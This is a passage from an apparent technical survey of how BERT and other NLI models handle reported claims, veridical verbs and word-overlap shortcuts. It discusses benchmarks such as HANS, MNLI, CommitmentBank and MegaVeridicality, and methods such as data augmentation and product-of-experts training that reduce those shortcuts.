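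Each sentence has a signature, given by its average ratings when affirmed and when negated. "David Plotz failed to change my mind" averaged −2.0 when affirmed and 1.67 when negated, close to the −/+ signature that theory assigns to "fail to". When Ross and Pavlick averaged the ratings across each verb's sentences, most verbs roughly matched their expected signatures.

People tended to take the complements of ◦/◦ verbs as true in affirmative sentences and false in negated ones, as though the verbs were +/−, even though ◦/◦ verbs entail neither. "The GAO has indicated that it is unwilling to compromise" scored 1.7 for the hypothesis that the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, is unwilling to compromise. The negated version scored −1.0, although an office that has not indicated its unwillingness may still be unwilling. Ross and Pavlick call this tendency the veridicality bias.

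Part of it may come from how they sorted the verbs. They gave ◦/◦ to every verb that was missing from their dictionary of signatures, and the resulting group of 93 includes "continue to" and "proceed to". Anyone who continued to smoke did smoke, so a reader who infers this is not biased. But the group also contains "say that", "claim that" and "believe that", and "indicate that" in the GAO example is a real case of a report that readers took as fact. (They had some reason to, since the GAO presumably knows whether it is willing to compromise.)

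Readers also treated the same verb very differently in different sentences. They rated the complement of "Everyone knows that the CPI is the most accurate" at 1.7, but that of "I know that I was born to succeed" at only 0.7. In a regression, signatures explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings, and Ross and Pavlick conclude that inferences depend heavily on context. That seems a little strong, because the verb itself explained about 72%. Much of the variation that signatures miss appears to come from verbs that share a signature but differ in how far readers trust them.

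### BERT on the same sentences

Ross and Pavlick then trained BERT on MNLI, after removing the pairs they had used to build their test. To compare its predictions with the ratings, they divided the human scale into three equal bands. They counted averages below −2/3 as contradiction, averages of 2/3 or more as entailment, and the rest as neutral. The percentages below show how often BERT's label matched the human one, regardless of what the signature predicts.

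| Signature | Example verbs | Sentences | Match when affirmed | Match when negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +/+ | realize that, know that | 212 | 62% | 29% |
| +/− | manage to, begin to | 100 | 57% | 73% |
| −/+ | forget to, fail to | 25 | 80% | 52% |
| ◦/+ | suspect that, explain that | 63 | 27% | 43% |
| ◦/− | attempt to | 28 | 11% | 71% |
| −/◦ | refuse to, decline to | 55 | 93% | 2% |
| +/◦ | show that, confirm that | 80 | 38% | 54% |
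| ◦/◦ | say that, hope to | 935 | 21% | 44% |
| All | | 1,498 | 34% | 44% |

BERT has the same bias as people, but it is stronger. Human ratings covered the full range from −2 to 2, whereas BERT assigned a probability above 99% to nearly all of its predictions on affirmative sentences. For the ◦/◦ verbs, BERT predicted entailment with near certainty where people only leaned toward it, and its labels matched theirs 21% of the time.

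If BERT answered "entailment" on nearly all of these sentences, as Ross and Pavlick's description suggests, that figure implies that the average human rating fell below the entailment band on most of them. People then have a mild overall bias toward believing the complement, which is strong in some sentences and absent in many others. The figure covers all 93 verbs, from "say that" to "try to", so it isn't an error rate for reported speech alone.

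BERT ranked the sentences better than it labeled them. Across all affirmative sentences, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the human scores, so the complements it favored more strongly were generally the ones people found more believable. The ranking is of little use to someone who sees only the label, or a probability that is almost always above 99%.

The lowest score in the table is 2%, for negated "refuse to", where BERT almost never gave the label that people gave. On hearing that someone did not refuse to speak, most people conclude that the person spoke, although under linguistic theory the sentence does not entail this. Like people, BERT treats plain affirmative reports as true, but it has not learned every inference that readers make beyond the literal meaning.

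### Swapping the verbs

A model that only checked for shared words would ignore the verb altogether. Ross and Pavlick tested whether BERT does so by putting verbs into sentences where they had not originally appeared. They replaced the main verb in "He attempted to overcome the sensation", for instance, to get "He tried to overcome the sensation". If BERT takes account of "try to", its predictions for many such altered sentences should resemble its usual predictions for "try to" more than its predictions for the dataset as a whole. They measured the difference between two sets of predictions, P and Q, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they move apart:

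D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log [P(x) / Q(x)]

For verbs such as "fail to" and "forget to" in affirmative sentences, BERT's predictions diverged by only 0.04 from its usual predictions for the verb, compared with 1.32 from its predictions for the whole dataset. BERT had clearly responded to the new verb. When Ross and Pavlick put the same verbs inside the complement, where they should not affect whether the complement is true, BERT's predictions diverged by 1.36 from the verb's usual predictions and by 0.04 from the overall ones. BERT therefore distinguishes a main verb from one in the complement.

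BERT's predictions also depend on the construction. Putting "try" into a "that" sentence produces ungrammatical sentences such as "I tried that the department had acted illegally". BERT's predictions for these stayed close to those for the unaltered sentences, so the word "tried" evidently does not affect its predictions in every construction.

The experiment is much less informative about ◦/◦ verbs. Swapping one into an affirmative sentence gave predictions that differed by 0.00 from the verb's usual ones and by 0.02 from the overall ones. These verbs make up most of the dataset, so their usual predictions were already close to the overall ones. BERT's mistakes with attributed claims can't come from a general insensitivity to verbs, but the swaps don't show how much "said" affects its predictions.

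### Sentences with almost no content

Readers may believe the GAO because they know what the GAO is. White, Rudinger and colleagues (2018), in *Lexicosyntactic Inference in Neural Models*, removed such clues by putting verbs into sentences like "Someone knew that a particular thing happened" and "Someone didn't know that a particular thing happened". Their dataset, MegaVeridicality, contains 3,938 sentences that use English clause-taking verbs in nine constructions. Ten people judged each sentence by answering "yes", "maybe or maybe not" or "no" to a question such as "Did that thing happen?"

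White and colleagues used it to test neural networks older than BERT that predict event factuality, the degree to which a text presents an event as having really happened. The models, trained on four datasets of news and web text, often predicted that an event had happened when the embedding verb implied that it had not. On a scale where positive numbers mean that the event happened, people rated "Someone was misinformed that something happened" at −2.62, while the combined models predicted 1.37. For "lied that something happened", the human score was −1.99 and the prediction 0.78. The combined predictions were about as good when White and colleagues hid the embedding verb from the models. The models had apparently learned that an affirmative sentence usually describes a real event and made rather little use of the verb.

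Human answers departed from the signatures even in these bare sentences. In *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2021) compared human answers with signatures for 618 MegaVeridicality items and found the poorest fit where theory predicts no inference. For example, "A particular person didn't refuse to do a particular thing" scored 2.1 out of 3 for the person having done it. So readers infer more than the signature predicts even when they know nothing about the speaker or the event. However, the comparison used verbs like "refuse to", so it does not show that the same is true of "said that".

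### What an F1 of 85% hides

The CommitmentBank includes the context that MegaVeridicality leaves out. Each item is a passage from a newspaper, a novel or a telephone conversation, with up to two sentences of context before a sentence containing an embedded clause. The verb that introduces the clause is always negated, in a question, modified by a word like "might", or in an "if" clause. For each item, at least eight people rated the speaker's commitment to the clause, from −3 (certain it is false) to 3 (certain it is true).

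In *Evaluating BERT for natural language inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2019) turned 556 of these items into NLI pairs, with the passage as the premise and the embedded clause as the hypothesis. They trained BERT on MNLI, on the CommitmentBank, or on both in turn, and wrote five simple rules for comparison. One rule labels any clause under a factive verb as entailment, and another labels "I don't think that ..." as contradiction. F1 in the table combines precision (the share of predicted labels that are right) with recall (the share of true labels the model finds).

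| System | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on MNLI | 77.6% | 66.7% |
| Five hand-written rules | 81.2% | 71.3% |
| BERT trained on CommitmentBank | 85.2% | 81.2% |
| BERT trained on MNLI, then CommitmentBank | 91.2% | 85.3% |
| People | 98.9% | 95.8% |

The model trained only on MNLI, as support checkers usually are, did worse than five simple rules. The best model scored 85.3% overall, but its F1 was 89.4% on the 203 test items that the rules get right and only 68.5% on the other 47. In one of those 47, BERT predicted that the speaker was Franz Kafka. The speaker, who is not human, had complained that nobody noticed and then added "Maybe they really thought I was Franz Kafka".

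All the models did poorly on neutral items, and neutral is the label that matters most for attributed claims. The test set has only 16 neutral items among 250, so a model could miss every one and still reach 93.6% accuracy. They are rare partly because Jiang and de Marneffe kept an item as entailment if at least 80% of its ratings lay from 1 to 3, but as neutral only if at least 80% were exactly 0. This excluded passages that divided readers, which are often the ones where it is unclear whether the speaker vouches for the clause. The CommitmentBank also has no plain affirmative reports, such as "The auditor said that the bank misled the regulator", so a good score on it is not evidence that a model can handle them.

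### Usual patterns and exceptions

In their later study, Jiang and de Marneffe trained BERT to predict human factuality scores, which range from −3 to 3, for events in seven datasets, including the CommitmentBank, MegaVeridicality and Ross and Pavlick's sentences. With training data from each dataset, its predictions correlated with the human scores at about 0.86 to 0.91 on six datasets and at 0.57 or below on the seventh, a small news dataset. When they trained BERT only on the four datasets of general news and web text, the correlation fell to 0.59 on the CommitmentBank and to 0.60 on MegaVeridicality, where an earlier model had reached 0.64.

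BERT seems to have learned the typical answer for each combination of verb, construction and negation. In Ross and Pavlick's sentences, the average variance within each combination was 0.64 for human scores but only 0.19 for BERT's predictions. BERT did well when a sentence followed the typical pattern but badly when the context overrode it. For example, most affirmative sentences with "convinced" suggest that the complement is true or at least possible, and BERT predicted 0.98 for "I was convinced that they would fetch up at the house in Soho". People rated the event −2, because the speaker then admits being mistaken.

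People also consider who is speaking when they judge whether a complement is true. "A witness remembered that ..." contains a factive verb, but readers rated one such complement only 1, probably because witnesses misremember, while BERT predicted 2.74. Two linguists sorted 250 of BERT's largest errors on Ross and Pavlick's sentences by the reasoning required and attributed 14 to the authority or credibility of the subject. That is a small share, but most of these short sentences contain little information about who is speaking or why anyone should believe them.

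### Chaining two inferences

To infer "A kid was playing a guitar" from "Someone realized that a boy was playing a guitar", a model has to recognize that "realized" implies the embedded clause is true and that a boy is a kid. If the verb is "believed", the first step fails and the conclusion doesn't follow. In *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality*, Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui (2021) built two-step inferences like this from 15 veridical verbs, which imply that the embedded clause is true, and 15 non-veridical verbs, which don't. For the second step they used either logical inferences with "and", "or" and "not", or pairs of image captions from an existing NLI dataset. They tested BERT after training it on MNLI or on the two kinds of single step, and asked crowd workers to judge 960 of the caption-based inferences. The table gives the percentage of correct answers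 on the caption-based inferences.

| Verb | Does the complement entail the hypothesis? | Correct answer | BERT trained on MNLI | BERT trained on single steps | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veridical | Yes | Entailment | 85.9% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Veridical | No | Not entailment | 28.4% | 8.9% | 98.8% |
| Non-veridical | Yes | Not entailment | 13.3% | 100% | 44.9% |
| Non-veridical | No | Not entailment | 31.1% | 100% | 99.6% |

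The 13.3% result qualifies the earlier finding that adding a new word or two to the hypothesis usually prevents BERT's false entailments. Here the hypothesis often paraphrases the complement, as when "The woman is putting makeup on the man" becomes "A man's face is being painted by a woman". The MNLI-trained model still accepted most of the attributed claims.

After training on the single steps, the model used a different shortcut and answered from the verb alone. It now rejected every attributed claim but accepted nearly any hypothesis after a veridical verb, even one unrelated to the complement. When Yanaka and colleagues added example chains for four veridical verbs, BERT reached 100% on the whole test. Adding chains also helped when they left out the training examples for the second step, so the model was probably matching new chains to familiar ones rather than combining inferences.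 *SETI* (Fu and Frank, 2023) extended the test to six pretrained models, with similar results. The models handled new combinations well if their training included examples of how such steps combine, and scored 40 to 100 percentage points lower if it did not.

People were nearly perfect on three of the four kinds of chain, but on the fourth they accepted more than half of the attributed claims. From "Someone believed that a man is jumping off a low wall", they tended to infer that a man was jumping a wall. Yanaka and colleagues suggest that readers judge the complement and pay little attention to the verb. The speaker is only "someone", so readers can't have been trusting a known and reliable source, but they may have assumed that people are usually right about something so easy to see.

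### What counts as an error

Whether those crowd workers made a mistake depends on how entailment is defined. They did under the sentence-meaning view, in which entailment depends only on words and grammar. Ziembicki, Wróblewska and Seweryn (2022) take a position close to this view in *Polish Natural Language Inference and Factivity*. They state that their models should predict the real semantic relation between two texts, not the one that people perceive, and they used labels from expert linguists for their 2,432 Polish examples. BERT-type models reached an F1 of about 89% on these labels.

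The speaker-meaning view is based on what a competent reader infers from a text. *Did It Happen?* (de Marneffe, Manning and Potts, 2012) gives the example of the sentence "United Widget said that its chairman resigned" in a *New York Times* article. A reader would conclude that the chairman had resigned, because the words "United Widget said" identify the source, and a company is a good source on its own chairman. If the source were known for spreading disinformation, the same reader might conclude that the event had not happened. A model that always answers "neutral" misses both inferences.

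De Marneffe and colleagues took 642 sentences from FactBank, a corpus of news reports, and asked ten ordinary readers per sentence whether they thought the event described had happened or would happen. FactBank's trained annotators had labeled the same events strictly from the wording, ignoring the credibility of the source. Among the sentences on which at least six readers agreed, FactBank lists the event's status as unknown in 156. Most readers chose "unknown" for only 21 of these and "certainly happened" for 94. In 78 of these sentences, the event was something that somebody had said or reported, with no "may" or "might". Readers were certain about 42 of the 45 with an ordinary "X said that ..." and 31 of the 33 with "..., X said". In a few of these cases, they were certain that the event had not happened.

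These are strong results, but they come from newswire, where most reported statements are true. De Marneffe and colleagues point out that blogs might give quite different results, and they could not test how much the publication contributed to readers' trust. Non-veridical verbs can also make readers doubt a claim. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) discusses the proposal that "John thinks A" weakly suggests that A is false.

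The choice between the two views changes a model's score. Of the BERT errors on FactBank that Jiang and de Marneffe examined, 44% were reported events that the corpus labels neutral but BERT predicted to be factual. Crowd workers also tend to label such events as factual, so many of these errors would have counted as correct under their labels. Ross and Pavlick say that an ideal model should reproduce the biases in their human ratings. A model less likely than their raters to treat what someone "said" as true would therefore score lower on their test.

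### Why agreement with readers is not enough

Readers in these experiments judged whether something happened, whereas a support checker has to determine whether the source states it. Suppose a hundred sentences in draft articles state as fact what their sources only attribute to someone, and the speakers were right in ninety cases. A checker that accepted speakers' claims as newspaper readers do would approve all hundred sentences and misjudge the source every time, even though ninety of the claims are true.

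Readers can also adjust their trust to the speaker, but a model may fail to. One sentence in de Marneffe and colleagues' data quotes a campaign manager who said that the rival candidate had tried to exploit a murder to win votes. Of the ten readers, five were certain that the claim was true, one thought it probable, three thought it possible, and one chose "unknown". A statistical classifier that de Marneffe and colleagues built to predict how readers would divide gave "certain" a probability of 0.86. It had learned that readers are usually certain of what news stories report with "said", and it did not adjust for the speaker being a political opponent. More recent models may not be much better, since *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a large test in which language models distinguished reliable from unreliable sources only slightly better than chance.

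A strict checker can also raise unnecessary warnings. In one FactBank sentence, a statement that a company's chief financial officer had resigned is followed by "the company said", and all ten readers were certain that he had. An editor would probably let a writer state the resignation as fact and cite that report, but a checker that follows the sentence-meaning view would flag it. In ordinary news, where such statements are common and mostly true, many of its warnings would concern claims that nobody disputes.

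## Where the shortcuts come from, and what retraining changes

A shortcut helps a model in training only if it gives the right labels. McCoy and colleagues checked how well the three HANS heuristics work on MNLI by counting the training pairs each one applies to and looking at their labels. Each row of the table includes the pairs in the rows below it.

| Heuristic | Pairs that fit it | Pairs that contradict it | How often the heuristic is right | Contradicting pairs as a share of MNLI |
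|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% | 0.066% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% | 0.018% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% | 0.015% |

The lexical overlap heuristic is right for 89% of the MNLI pairs it applies to, while BERT is right for 84% of MNLI as a whole. Getting all 261 exceptions wrong adds less than 0.07 percentage points to a model's training error. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, also counted the pairs with full overlap and found nearly the same numbers: 2,139 entailments, 172 contradictions and 69 neutral pairs.

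Even the 261 exceptions are weak evidence against the heuristic. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning a separate rule that a negation in only the premise means contradiction, and still use overlap for everything else. That leaves 128 exceptions, about one in every 3,000 training pairs. Such a rule would also explain why, in the pilot by McCoy and Linzen, most of the right answers were for premises that happened to contain a negation.

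The counts also limit how much a model could learn from MNLI about attributed claims. A hypothesis that repeats a reported clause word for word is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. Any such pair with a label other than entailment must therefore be among the 58 in the last row. The pair about the column "arguing that liberal education reform has been an unmitigated failure" is one of them. Some of the others presumably involve negation or "if" instead, so the real number is probably lower still. (The count leaves out pairs that reword the claim.)

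Only 0.6% of the pairs in MNLI have full overlap, so BERT probably learned the shortcut from partial overlap too, which is far more common. Ravuru and Srivastava found that in 39% of the entailments in their sample, the two texts shared more than half the words of the shorter one. Of all the pairs with this much overlap, 54% were entailments, compared with a third of the whole sample. When they rewrote pairs to remove this and two similar overlap patterns, the predicted probability of entailment fell by 11 to 15 percentage points on average. A model that grows more confident of entailment as overlap increases would be especially confident on HANS, where every pair has full overlap.

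### Clues that crowd workers leave

Since MNLI covers many kinds of text, McCoy and colleagues suspect that exceptions to the shortcuts are rare because of how workers wrote the pairs, whatever their subject. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) suggests that workers saved effort by reusing the premise's words in the entailed sentence. The workers had little reason to reorder all of those words when writing a sentence that does not follow from the premise.

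Other habits give away the label even without the premise. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reports results for a simple classifier that sees only the hypothesis and looks only at single words and pairs of neighboring words. The classifier labeled a large share of the SNLI and MNLI test pairs correctly, well above what it would get by always guessing the most common label. It could not have done better than that if the label depended only on how the two texts relate.

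One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For the entailed hypothesis, the crowd worker replaced the details with a vague count ("There are at least three people on a loading dock"). For the neutral one, the worker added a motive, that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family. A classifier can learn to recognize both habits. Negation is another clue to the label. In Ravuru and Srivastava's sample, 32% of the contradictions had a negation word in the hypothesis, and 53% of the hypotheses with such a word were contradictions.

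*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) extended the test to ten datasets. On six of them, the hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label, according to a summary in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019). *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) also found clues to the label in three datasets whose hypotheses came from language models instead of crowd workers. A classifier trained on one of these datasets did better on the other two than on SNLI, so the language models seem to share patterns of their own.

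These results are good evidence that crowdsourced pairs contain clues to their labels, but they don't directly concern overlap, because measuring overlap requires the premise as well as the hypothesis. A model can also resist one kind of clue and rely on the other. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) reports that ordinary BERT scored only 4 points below the best achievable result on the MNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, but was more vulnerable to word overlap on HANS.

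### Adding HANS-like pairs to the training data

If BERT fails on HANS because MNLI has so few exceptions, adding exceptions should help. McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new pairs from the thirty HANS templates, none of them identical to a pair in HANS, and added them to MNLI. BERT then scored 100% in all six groups of HANS, and its accuracy on MNLI hardly changed, going from 84.1% to 84.4%. Two of the older models became less accurate on MNLI. Decomposable Attention fell from 72.4% to 66.0% and SPINN from 67.0% to 63.9%.

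A perfect score on these templates might mean only that BERT had memorized them. McCoy and colleagues therefore trained it five more times, each time leaving out six of the thirty templates and testing it on those six.

| Withheld template | Correct label | BERT trained on MNLI | BERT trained on MNLI and the other templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | Not entailment | 0% | 100% |
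| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. → The doctors saw the manager. | Not entailment | 25% | 97% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. → The presidents saw the tourists. | Not entailment | 39% | 8% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | Not entailment | 0% | 0% |
| The authors were supported by the tourists. → The tourists supported the authors. | Entailment | 100% | 0% |
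| The athlete who the judges saw called the manager. → The judges saw the athlete. | Entailment | 98% | 20% |

BERT clearly learned something general about word order, since it now rejected every swap of subject and object without having seen that template. The passives show how the same training can go wrong. When McCoy and colleagues withheld the entailed passives, BERT still saw 1,000 non-entailed passives, and it then rejected every entailed one. When they withheld the non-entailed passives, it accepted all of them. In both cases, it had apparently learned to associate passive premises with one label. The 8% for "and" probably has a similar cause, because the entailed sentences with "and" were still in the training data.

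The extra training also helped beyond HANS. On the non-entailed comparisons from Dasgupta and colleagues ("The woman is more cheerful than the man"), it raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% on short sentences, like most of those in HANS, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones.

### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy and colleagues drew these conclusions from single training runs, which can mislead. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. The copies all started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training pairs.

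On MNLI's development set, the copies all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and on average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs. But on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with an average of 19%. Accuracy also varied widely on other templates, from 4% to 76% on sentences like the one about the judge behind the manager, and from 14% to 70% on clauses under "unless" or "if". Some errors hardly varied, and no copy got more than 4% of the non-entailed passives right.

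The counts in MNLI help explain how equal scores can hide such differences. The development set has 9,815 pairs, and if exceptions to the lexical overlap heuristic are as rare there as in the training data, only six or seven of those pairs are exceptions. A copy that gets them all wrong loses less than 0.07 percentage points, while the best and worst copies differ by 1.2 points. A network that tracks who did what to whom and one that ignores it can fit MNLI about equally well, so small accidents during training decide which one results. The study proposes using training data that covers more constructions, or models with a stronger built-in preference for grammatical rules.

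In one of the 526 development pairs that every copy got wrong, the premise states that 58 percent of a hospital company's beds are empty, and the hypothesis adds "said the report". MNLI's label is entailment, although the premise mentions no report. The annotators treated the attribution as unimportant, and BERT's answer is arguably better.

### Swapping subjects and objects

Min and colleagues used a much smaller addition to the training data to test two explanations for BERT's failures. BERT may not adequately represent the grammar it needs (the "representational inadequacy" hypothesis), or it may represent the grammar but not use it, because MNLI so rarely requires it (the "missed connection" hypothesis). If the second hypothesis is right, a few examples of one construction should improve BERT's performance on others too, whereas under the first it will need many examples of each.

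Their most successful method works as follows.

1. Take a hypothesis from MNLI that has a subject, a verb and an object, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos."
2. Swap the subject and the object to get "16 El Grecos contain this small collection."
3. Use the original sentence as the premise and the swapped one as the hypothesis, with the label neutral.
4. Add 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI and train BERT as usual.

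The labels on the added pairs are sometimes wrong (if the buyer met the seller, the seller probably met the buyer), but accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. Adding 1,215 pairs raised accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS from 28% to 73%, averaged over 15 runs. Accuracy on sentences with swapped subjects and objects rose from 19% to 100%, and 405 added pairs, about 0.1% of the training data, were enough for that. Accuracy also rose on constructions that were not in the added pairs, including from 33% to 83% on relative clauses such as "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw".

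BERT seems to have represented subjects and objects even before retraining. But accuracy on the passives reached only 13% with the largest addition, which suggests that BERT represents them weakly. The retraining that produced the gains also lowered accuracy on the entailed lexical overlap pairs from 96% to 77%.

Adding scrambled sentences with random labels did not help BERT, so a hint that word order matters was not enough. Scrambling can work better when the scrambled pairs have their own label. In *Towards preserving word order importance through FORCED INVALIDATION*, Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023) added a fourth label, "invalid", for scrambled pairs and trained the model on equal numbers of normal and scrambled pairs. Accuracy rose from 0.6% to 38.1% on the non-entailed subsequence pairs and from 2.7% to 11.5% on the constituent pairs.

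Another option is to rewrite the training data so that a surface pattern no longer predicts the label. Sun, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models*, aim for data in which each value b of a pattern, such as high or low overlap, occurs about equally often with every label:

N(entailment, b) ≈ N(neutral, b) ≈ N(contradiction, b)

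A language model found the patterns and rewrote examples until each pattern appeared about equally often with each label, so that the patterns would not help predict the label. Retraining on these examples improved HANS scores only slightly, from 69.4% to 72.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 65.5% to 67.0% for Gemma2-9B, and both models lost half a point on MNLI.

### Training alongside a biased model

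Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, leave the training pairs as they are and reduce what the model can gain from using overlap. They first train a deliberately crude model that sees only overlap features: whether the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, whether all its words are in the premise, what percentage of them are, and two measures of how similar the words are in meaning. Then they train the main model together with the crude one, in an arrangement called a product of experts. If b holds the crude model's probabilities and p the main model's, the combined prediction is

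p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

This amounts to multiplying the two probabilities for each label and rescaling the results so they add up to one. Training adjusts only the main model, to make p̂ as accurate as possible. At test time, only the main model makes predictions.

Suppose the crude model gives a high-overlap pair a probability of 0.90 for entailment and 0.05 for each of the other labels, and the main model still gives each label one third. The product then equals the crude model's prediction. If the correct label is entailment, the error (the negative logarithm of that label's probability) is only 0.11, so the main model gains little from learning that overlap means entailment. If the correct label is neutral, the error is 3.0. To make neutral and entailment equally probable in the product, the main model has to make neutral 18 times as probable as entailment, and it can't do that by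 relying on overlap. In ordinary training, the error would be 1.1 in both cases.

A simpler method, reweighting, multiplies each pair's influence on training by one minus the probability the crude model assigns to the correct label. The high-overlap pair above would have a weight of 0.10 if its correct label is entailment and 0.95 if it is neutral.

With ordinary training, Clark and colleagues' BERT scored 62.4% on HANS overall. The product of experts raised this to 67.9% and reweighting to 69.2%, while accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.2% to 83.0% and 83.5% respectively. They also tried a "learned mixin", in which the main model sets how much weight the crude model gets for each pair. It tended to give the crude model no weight unless they added a penalty for doing so, and they set the size of that penalty using the test data, which somewhat inflated the results.

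Overall HANS scores may not show that a model is simply rejecting more hypotheses. Min and colleagues collected results by group for several methods, including another team's product of experts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training of BERT | Entailed: lexical overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: lexical overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
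|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI only | 96% | 99% | 99% | 28% | 5% | 13% |
| 1,215 swapped pairs added | 77% | 85% | 97% | 73% | 23% | 18% |
| Product of experts | 94% | 96% | 98% | 62% | 19% | 30% |
| Learned mixin with penalty | 68% | 84% | 81% | 77% | 45% | 60% |

The learned mixin looks best on the non-entailed pairs, but it also mislabels about a third of the entailed lexical overlap pairs as non-entailed. The product of experts improves less on the non-entailed pairs but loses almost no accuracy on the entailed ones. No method gets even half of the non-entailed subsequence pairs right.

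These methods require someone to know about the shortcut beforehand. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) avoids this by using a weak learner as the crude model, with no hand-picked features. The weak learner still comes to rely heavily on word overlap, and training against it improved results on the non-entailed HANS pairs but made them slightly worse on MNLI.

Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns that UNMASK had found automatically to correct BERT and RoBERTa. Their best method for HANS combined a product of experts with extra weight for rare combinations of pattern and label. It raised BERT's score from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%, so even the uncorrected RoBERTa did better than the corrected BERT.

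### Larger pretrained models

In *Generalization in NLI*, Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) compared this kind of improvement with several changes to the model itself. Starting from a larger or better pretrained network and training it on MNLI as usual worked best. The table gives averages over at least three runs. A model that always answers "entailment" would score 50% on HANS.

| Model | Parameters | MNLI | HANS |
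|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-medium | 42 million | 80.0% | 52.0% |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 84.0% | 69.0% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 86.5% | 77.8% |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 87.5% | 77.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 90.0% | 82.1% |

Size helped only above a certain point, since the four smallest versions of BERT all stayed close to 50%. Other factors also mattered, since ALBERT, which shares its weights across layers, reached 69.2% with 11 million parameters.

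Bhargava and colleagues obtained the 69.0% for BERT-base with their own training program. The same model scored 54.0% with a widely used standard program, and published results for it range from 50.0% to 62.5%. A reported gain of five or ten points on HANS can therefore be smaller than the difference between two laboratories' baselines.

Longer training on MNLI also improved HANS scores, although it barely changed the larger models' MNLI scores. Bhargava and colleagues point to earlier work that traced this improvement to the few MNLI pairs that resemble HANS. Models take longer to learn those pairs, and removing them eliminates the benefit of extra training. The scarcity of such pairs may also explain why Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model, reached only 69.4% in Sun and colleagues' experiment. They used 10,000 MNLI pairs, which would contain only about seven exceptions to the lexical overlap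 heuristic.

A model that scores well on HANS can still prefer entailment. Bhargava and colleagues took training pairs about which BERT-base and RoBERTa-base were unsure and randomly misspelled 30% of the content words. Accuracy on entailed pairs rose by 12 to 36 points and accuracy on contradictions fell by 8 to 29, although random misspellings should not favor any label. The models were more likely to answer "entailment" when they could make less sense of the text, which is the more harmful error for a support checker.

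### Data, architecture and pretraining

Of the possible sources of these shortcuts, training data has the most direct evidence. Training ESIM on HANS-like pairs raised its accuracy on the non-entailed groups from 1–2% to 100%, with no change to its design. Zhang and Pavlick ran nearly the reverse experiment. They trained Llama-2-7B on MNLI and then on synthetic pairs in which every entailment had full overlap and no other pair did. Its accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS dropped toward zero.

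Their main question was whether ordinary synthetic data has a similar effect. A second copy of Llama-2-7B, also trained on MNLI, generated 1.8 million new pairs. Full overlap was more than twice as common among the synthetic entailments as among MNLI's (3.9% against 1.6%), but it predicted the label only slightly better. Of the synthetic pairs with full overlap, 92% were entailments, compared with 90% in MNLI. Training on a random sample of the synthetic pairs usually raised HANS scores less, or lowered them more, than training on additional MNLI pairs. Zhang and Pavlick had predicted that MNLI scores would rise while HANS scores fell, but this happened clearly for only one of six starting models. Synthetic data does not seem to strengthen the shortcut much unless it makes overlap a clearly better predictor than it already was.

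Architecture mostly limits what a model can learn from better data. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, and even after training on HANS-like pairs it got only 26% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs right. Changing the design can also leave the shortcut in place. Bhargava and colleagues built models that process the premise and the hypothesis separately, hoping to force them to learn more abstract patterns. When they trained the encoders on the task, these models reached 77% to 79% on MNLI but stayed at 51% to 53% on HANS.

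Pretraining seems to determine how much a model can learn from a few exceptions. RoBERTa-base and BERT-base are similar in size and design, and both were trained on the same MNLI pairs, but RoBERTa, which had more extensive pretraining, scored about nine points higher on HANS. UNMASK also found three patterns associated with contradiction that BERT used and RoBERTa did not. RoBERTa's advantage does not extend to every shortcut. When Ravuru and Srivastava trained both models to detect toxic comments, RoBERTa did slightly worse than BERT on the groups of comments where mentions of race, religion or other identities were most misleading.

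Supplying information about meaning directly is no substitute. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, added Abstract Meaning Representations (AMRs), which are graphs of who did what to whom in a sentence, to BERT's input during training. If BERT failed only for lack of this information, the graphs should have helped. Its HANS score instead fell from 52% to 47% with the graphs written out as text and to 49% with the graphs encoded by a separate network. (In prompts to GPT-4o, the graphs raised the HANS score from 82% to 87%, but mainly because the model rejected more hypotheses, and its MNLI score fell from 91% to 75%.)

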